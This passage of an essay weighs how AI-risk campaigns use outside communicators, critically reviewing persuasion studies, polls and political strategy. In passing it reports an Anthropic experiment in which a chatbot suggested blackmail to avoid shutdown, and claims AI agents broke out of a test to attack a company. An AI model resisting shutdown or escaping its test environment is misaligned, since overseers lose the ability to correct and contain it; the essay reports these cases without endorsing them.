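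Communicators such as Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, could give a campaign an audience that a researcher in San Francisco would struggle to reach, even if that audience found him credible. Oganah was born in Kenya, spent most of her adult life in London and posts on TikTok, mainly about AI and work. About 70% of her audience are women, and many of her followers are in East Africa and the African diaspora. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that her audience might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world.

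Sponsorship could reduce the trust that makes the video makers useful. A creator whom a campaign pays to talk about AI has a stake in what she says that an independent creator doesn't obviously have. The industry's allies already make this point. The investor Marc Andreessen has called such efforts "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money", and David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Andreessen invests in AI and Sacks runs a political fund that campaigns on it, so both have motives of their own. Nobody appears to have tested whether a sponsor's name makes a video about AI risk less convincing.

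A sponsored creator may not share the sponsor's view either. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode with ControlAI, wrote that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone, though he takes the idea seriously. He has also interviewed critics of AI companies' hype and an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that smarter-than-human AI would wipe out humanity, in unsponsored videos on his personal channel. Green's doubts probably make him more believable to sceptical viewers, but they may also leave those viewers less worried than ControlAI would like.

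### Stephen Hawking and Pope Leo

Famous outsiders warned about AI long before anyone paid video makers to do it. In 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in the British newspaper *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks.

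Outsiders and an AI researcher wrote the article together, so its success can't show that outsiders do better than AI researchers. Hawking was one of the most famous scientists alive, and the headline named only him, but he had never done AI research. Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, but few newspaper readers would have known his name. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute that same year, so he was a campaigner as well as a physicist. Readers may have noticed the article because of Hawking and believed its argument because of Russell, or they may have assumed that a genius in physics would understand computers too.

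Pope Leo XIV is a clearer example of a popular outsider. Shortly after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026 how they felt about a list of people, groups and other names in the news. Angelo (2026) points out in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* that only Leo and the comedian Stephen Colbert received more positive than negative ratings.

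| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Don't know | Net favourability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | 42% | 36% | 8% | 14% | +34 |
| Stephen Colbert | 35% | 21% | 25% | 19% | +10 |
| Donald Trump | 41% | 6% | 53% | – | −12 |
| AI | 26% | 27% | 46% | 1% | −20 |

The 54-point gap between Leo and AI is weak evidence that he could persuade people about AI's risks. The poll compared him with a technology and included no AI executives or researchers. Someone who dislikes AI might still believe an engineer who explains what is wrong with it. Half of the voters were also neutral about Leo or had no view of him, so his score is high partly because few voters disliked him.

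More importantly, the question measured Leo's popularity, not his credibility on AI. Voters may well think the pope is honest, and he doesn't sell AI. They might also accept his authority on what work means to people, because popes have written about workers' rights since 1891. But he has to rely on researchers to tell him whether an AI system could escape human control, and listeners would soon realise this. They would probably take a warning from him more seriously if it dealt with the moral question and left the technical one to somebody else.

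### Whether a short article or video raises concern

A video that reaches many people is useful only if it changes their views. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to reduce threats to humanity's survival by informing the public, tested whether videos and news articles about the danger from AI do this. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys for it, each with 50 people in the United States or the Netherlands recruited through Prolific. Participants listed and ranked events that could cause human extinction in the next century, and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. They then read an article or watched a video and answered again.

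On average, 40% of participants moved AI up their ranking or added it for the first time, with a range of 26% to 64% across individual surveys. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

Without a control group, the study can't show how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Participants had just watched a video about AI and extinction, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear, and some may have named AI only because it was fresh in their minds. The scoring also counted any rise as a success but grouped falls with no change, which would make random changes in answers between the two rounds look like growing awareness. Georgiadis didn't measure how long the effect lasted. One reader of the results added that Prolific's users were unusually liberal and educated, and that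 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

Some of the items probably worked better than others. With 50 people in each survey, chance would typically spread the results of ten equally effective items over about 20 percentage points, and the actual spread was 38. But the items differed in length, content, medium and speaker, so the reason is unknown. A CNN clip featuring Hawking seemed especially effective, and one reader credited his reputation as a genius. Another credited James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who also appears in the clip, for explaining the danger so smoothly. Neither man was an AI researcher, which is weak evidence in favour of outsiders.

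Participants generally considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels, so online creators may have less credibility even if they reach more people.

Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, later ran a smaller pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family and the rest from Prolific. Each person spent about three minutes reading one of four texts. One reported experts' concerns, one explained how an AI might pursue its goals too literally, one compared superintelligent AI to a familiar situation, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

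These percentages are much weaker evidence than they appear. Wilson didn't measure participants' opinions before they read the texts. He asked them afterward how much the text had changed their opinions, and friends or paid strangers may have said that it had out of politeness. He also had no comparison group that read an unrelated text. He cites Cohen's f as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact on concern, but that statistic measures how much the four groups differed from one another. It would have been close to zero if all four texts had been equally persuasive, even if they had all been very persuasive.

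The pilot was also too small to rank the texts. With 25 people reading each one, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 SD between two texts. The story about gradually losing control had the highest average, the text on literal goals had the lowest, and the text that relied on experts' authority was in between, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

Short articles and videos probably raise people's stated concern for at least a few minutes, since Brodeur and colleagues changed beliefs about AI with short texts in a study that did have a control group. But multiplying the Observatory's 6.8-point rise by the 1.6 million views of a YouTube video would be a mistake, because the participants were paid to pay attention, unlike people scrolling through their phones.

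### Accuracy

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel about AI has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. The new title succeeded because it was more alarming, but it presented a detail as the main story. Communicators whose income depends on views have a reason to choose titles this way.

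Researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, which makes it especially hard to describe accurately in a title. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts say no scientific evidence supports claims that humanity is in imminent danger. In a survey cited in Wilson's text on experts' views, most of 2,700 AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5% or more. Both can be true, because a danger can be serious without being imminent. An accurate title would have to say that many experts see a small chance of disaster and disagree about when it might happen, which would not work well for a video.

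Advocates of outside communicators reply that researchers often fail to convey anything at all. Ladish told the Berkeley fellows that terms such as "mesa-optimizers" (systems that develop goals of their own during training) mean nothing to most people. Singh says he can explain the threat to his parents, and he blames researchers who treat explaining things to non-specialists as a nuisance. An accurate lecture doesn't inform people who can't follow it. A researcher could also check a video maker's script, though the video maker would still choose the title.

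Sherman's career shows how an outsider's strong language can go wrong. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, hired him as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said that people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted his words. In April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and the suspect had written online about the extinction risk from AI. Transformer argues that climate campaigners have also told the public that its survival is at stake without provoking comparable violence, and that organised politics gives angry people a better way to act.

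A less obvious problem arises when a communicator talks about one danger but is more worried about another. Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners must take "side roads" to it through jobs, children and data centres. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue for leading with everyday harms, which they expect to create public demand for rules that also reduce larger risks. A parent who joined a campaign about chatbots and later found that its organisers cared mostly about human extinction might feel misled. McCoy would reply that the dangers have the same cause, which is that a few investors and executives are gathering enormous power with nothing to restrain them. That answer works only if the organisers explain this connection openly from the start.

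### Whether unrepresentative messengers put women off

A related argument is that people listen to those who resemble them. In August 2023, Siebe Rozendal commented on Rethink Priorities' survey on why people disagreed with the extinction statement. He suspected that many people decide what to think by asking whether "people like me" are concerned. He thought the movement should diversify its messengers, since the people warning about AI were largely "nerdy white men" like himself.

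David Moss, who wrote the survey report, replied that the evidence seemed to contradict this. If a shortage of women among the messengers made women less receptive, women should be less worried than men, but his organisation's surveys had found them more supportive of regulation and of a pause in AI development, and more likely to expect harm. Rozendal accepted the point.

Later polls are consistent with Moss. In the NBC poll, AI's net favourability was −41 among women aged 18 to 49 and +2 among men over 50. Transformer cites a 2025 report by the Seismic Foundation, a communications group that works on AI safety, in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

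Moss's reply shows that male messengers have not left women less worried than men, but women might be even more worried if they heard more from other women. Women's worry may come from their jobs or from news about faked sexual images rather than from researchers. The reply also doesn't cover race, religion or class, which Rozendal's phrase "people like me" includes. As Moss noted, it would be fairly simple to run an experiment that gave people the same message from different messengers.

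People who worry about AI also do not necessarily take part in the movement. Women remain scarce in AI safety, particularly in technical work, and Transformer describes the protesters at a San Francisco march in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. More varied messengers might do more to bring people into the movement than to change their opinions, but Moss's surveys did not measure the effect on participation.

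### Politics and timing

AI is not yet firmly associated with either American party, and well-known outsiders could change that. The Washington Times (2026) reports that voters in the NBC poll trusted neither party to deal with AI adequately, with a third saying neither was good at it and 24% saying the two were about the same. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct the poll, called the issue "up for grabs". Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit, says that money pouring into the opposing camps has already polarised the field, with policymakers either embracing AI safety or pushing back against it.

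The movement's most prominent political ally is Sanders, whom many conservatives would reject whatever he said. The Future of Life Institute has tried to avoid this problem by recruiting people who disagree about nearly everything else. Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left and Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right all support its declaration of priorities for AI policy. This alliance makes it harder to dismiss the cause as one party's project, but it works less well when a voter hears from only one of the four and strongly dislikes that person. A local doctor or priest would be less politically divisive but would have a much smaller audience.

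Warnings can also get attention too early. In 2023, some people who were worried about extinction feared that this had happened. They argued that if dangerous AI was still decades away, the public would see years of useful products and no catastrophe, politicians who had spoken up would look foolish, and people would stop listening just as the danger became real. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so the warnings would look more reasonable every year. The second group has been closer to the truth so far, because by 2026 AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked a real company. Anyone who attaches a date to a prediction still risks a false alarm, and a video maker who needs a dramatic story is likely to choose the earliest date available.

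An older worry was that publicity would attract people who wanted to build the technology. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought the risk of extinction to a wide readership in 2014, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. That worry was a good reason for discretion when few companies were trying to build such systems, but it is a poor one now that the largest technology companies are racing to do so.

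### Persuading policymakers instead

Campaigners could ignore the public and talk to the people who write the laws. For about a decade, the movement's donors mostly funded this approach, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to urge elite institutions to take the danger seriously. A private briefing reaches few people, but one that persuades ten members of the right committee may do more for safety testing than a video with a million views.

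Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He told Transformer that AI safety's strongest assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could damage both. He also expects a broad coalition to drop extinction risk in favour of more popular causes that may not be good policy, such as a ban on new data centres. This fear is reasonable, since extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in the Seismic Foundation's research.

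McCoy replies that Congress will pass AI laws one way or another, and that whoever takes part will shape them. Leading the Future, a fund backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. He thinks experts with good arguments can't match that unless they have voters, workers and customers on their side. Even some of the field's founding figures seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spent years treating public persuasion as a distraction, but in 2026 Soares was touring with the book and speaking at a protest.

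Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion influences policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that economic elites dominate American policymaking. Paul Burstein reviewed the research and found that opinion does influence policy, and more so on issues the public cares about a great deal. If Burstein is right, outside communicators should try to make AI matter more to people who already want it regulated, rather than persuade others, because support for safety standards is already so broad that few people are left to persuade. By contrast, when NBC News asked voters for the most important issue facing the country, AI was not among the nine options, and only 1% volunteered an issue not on the list.

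Sherman describes his aim similarly, telling Transformer that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligent AI is bad than to persuade them that "they can make a difference". A neighbour who has phoned her senator may be better at that than any scientist, even if she knows far less about AI.
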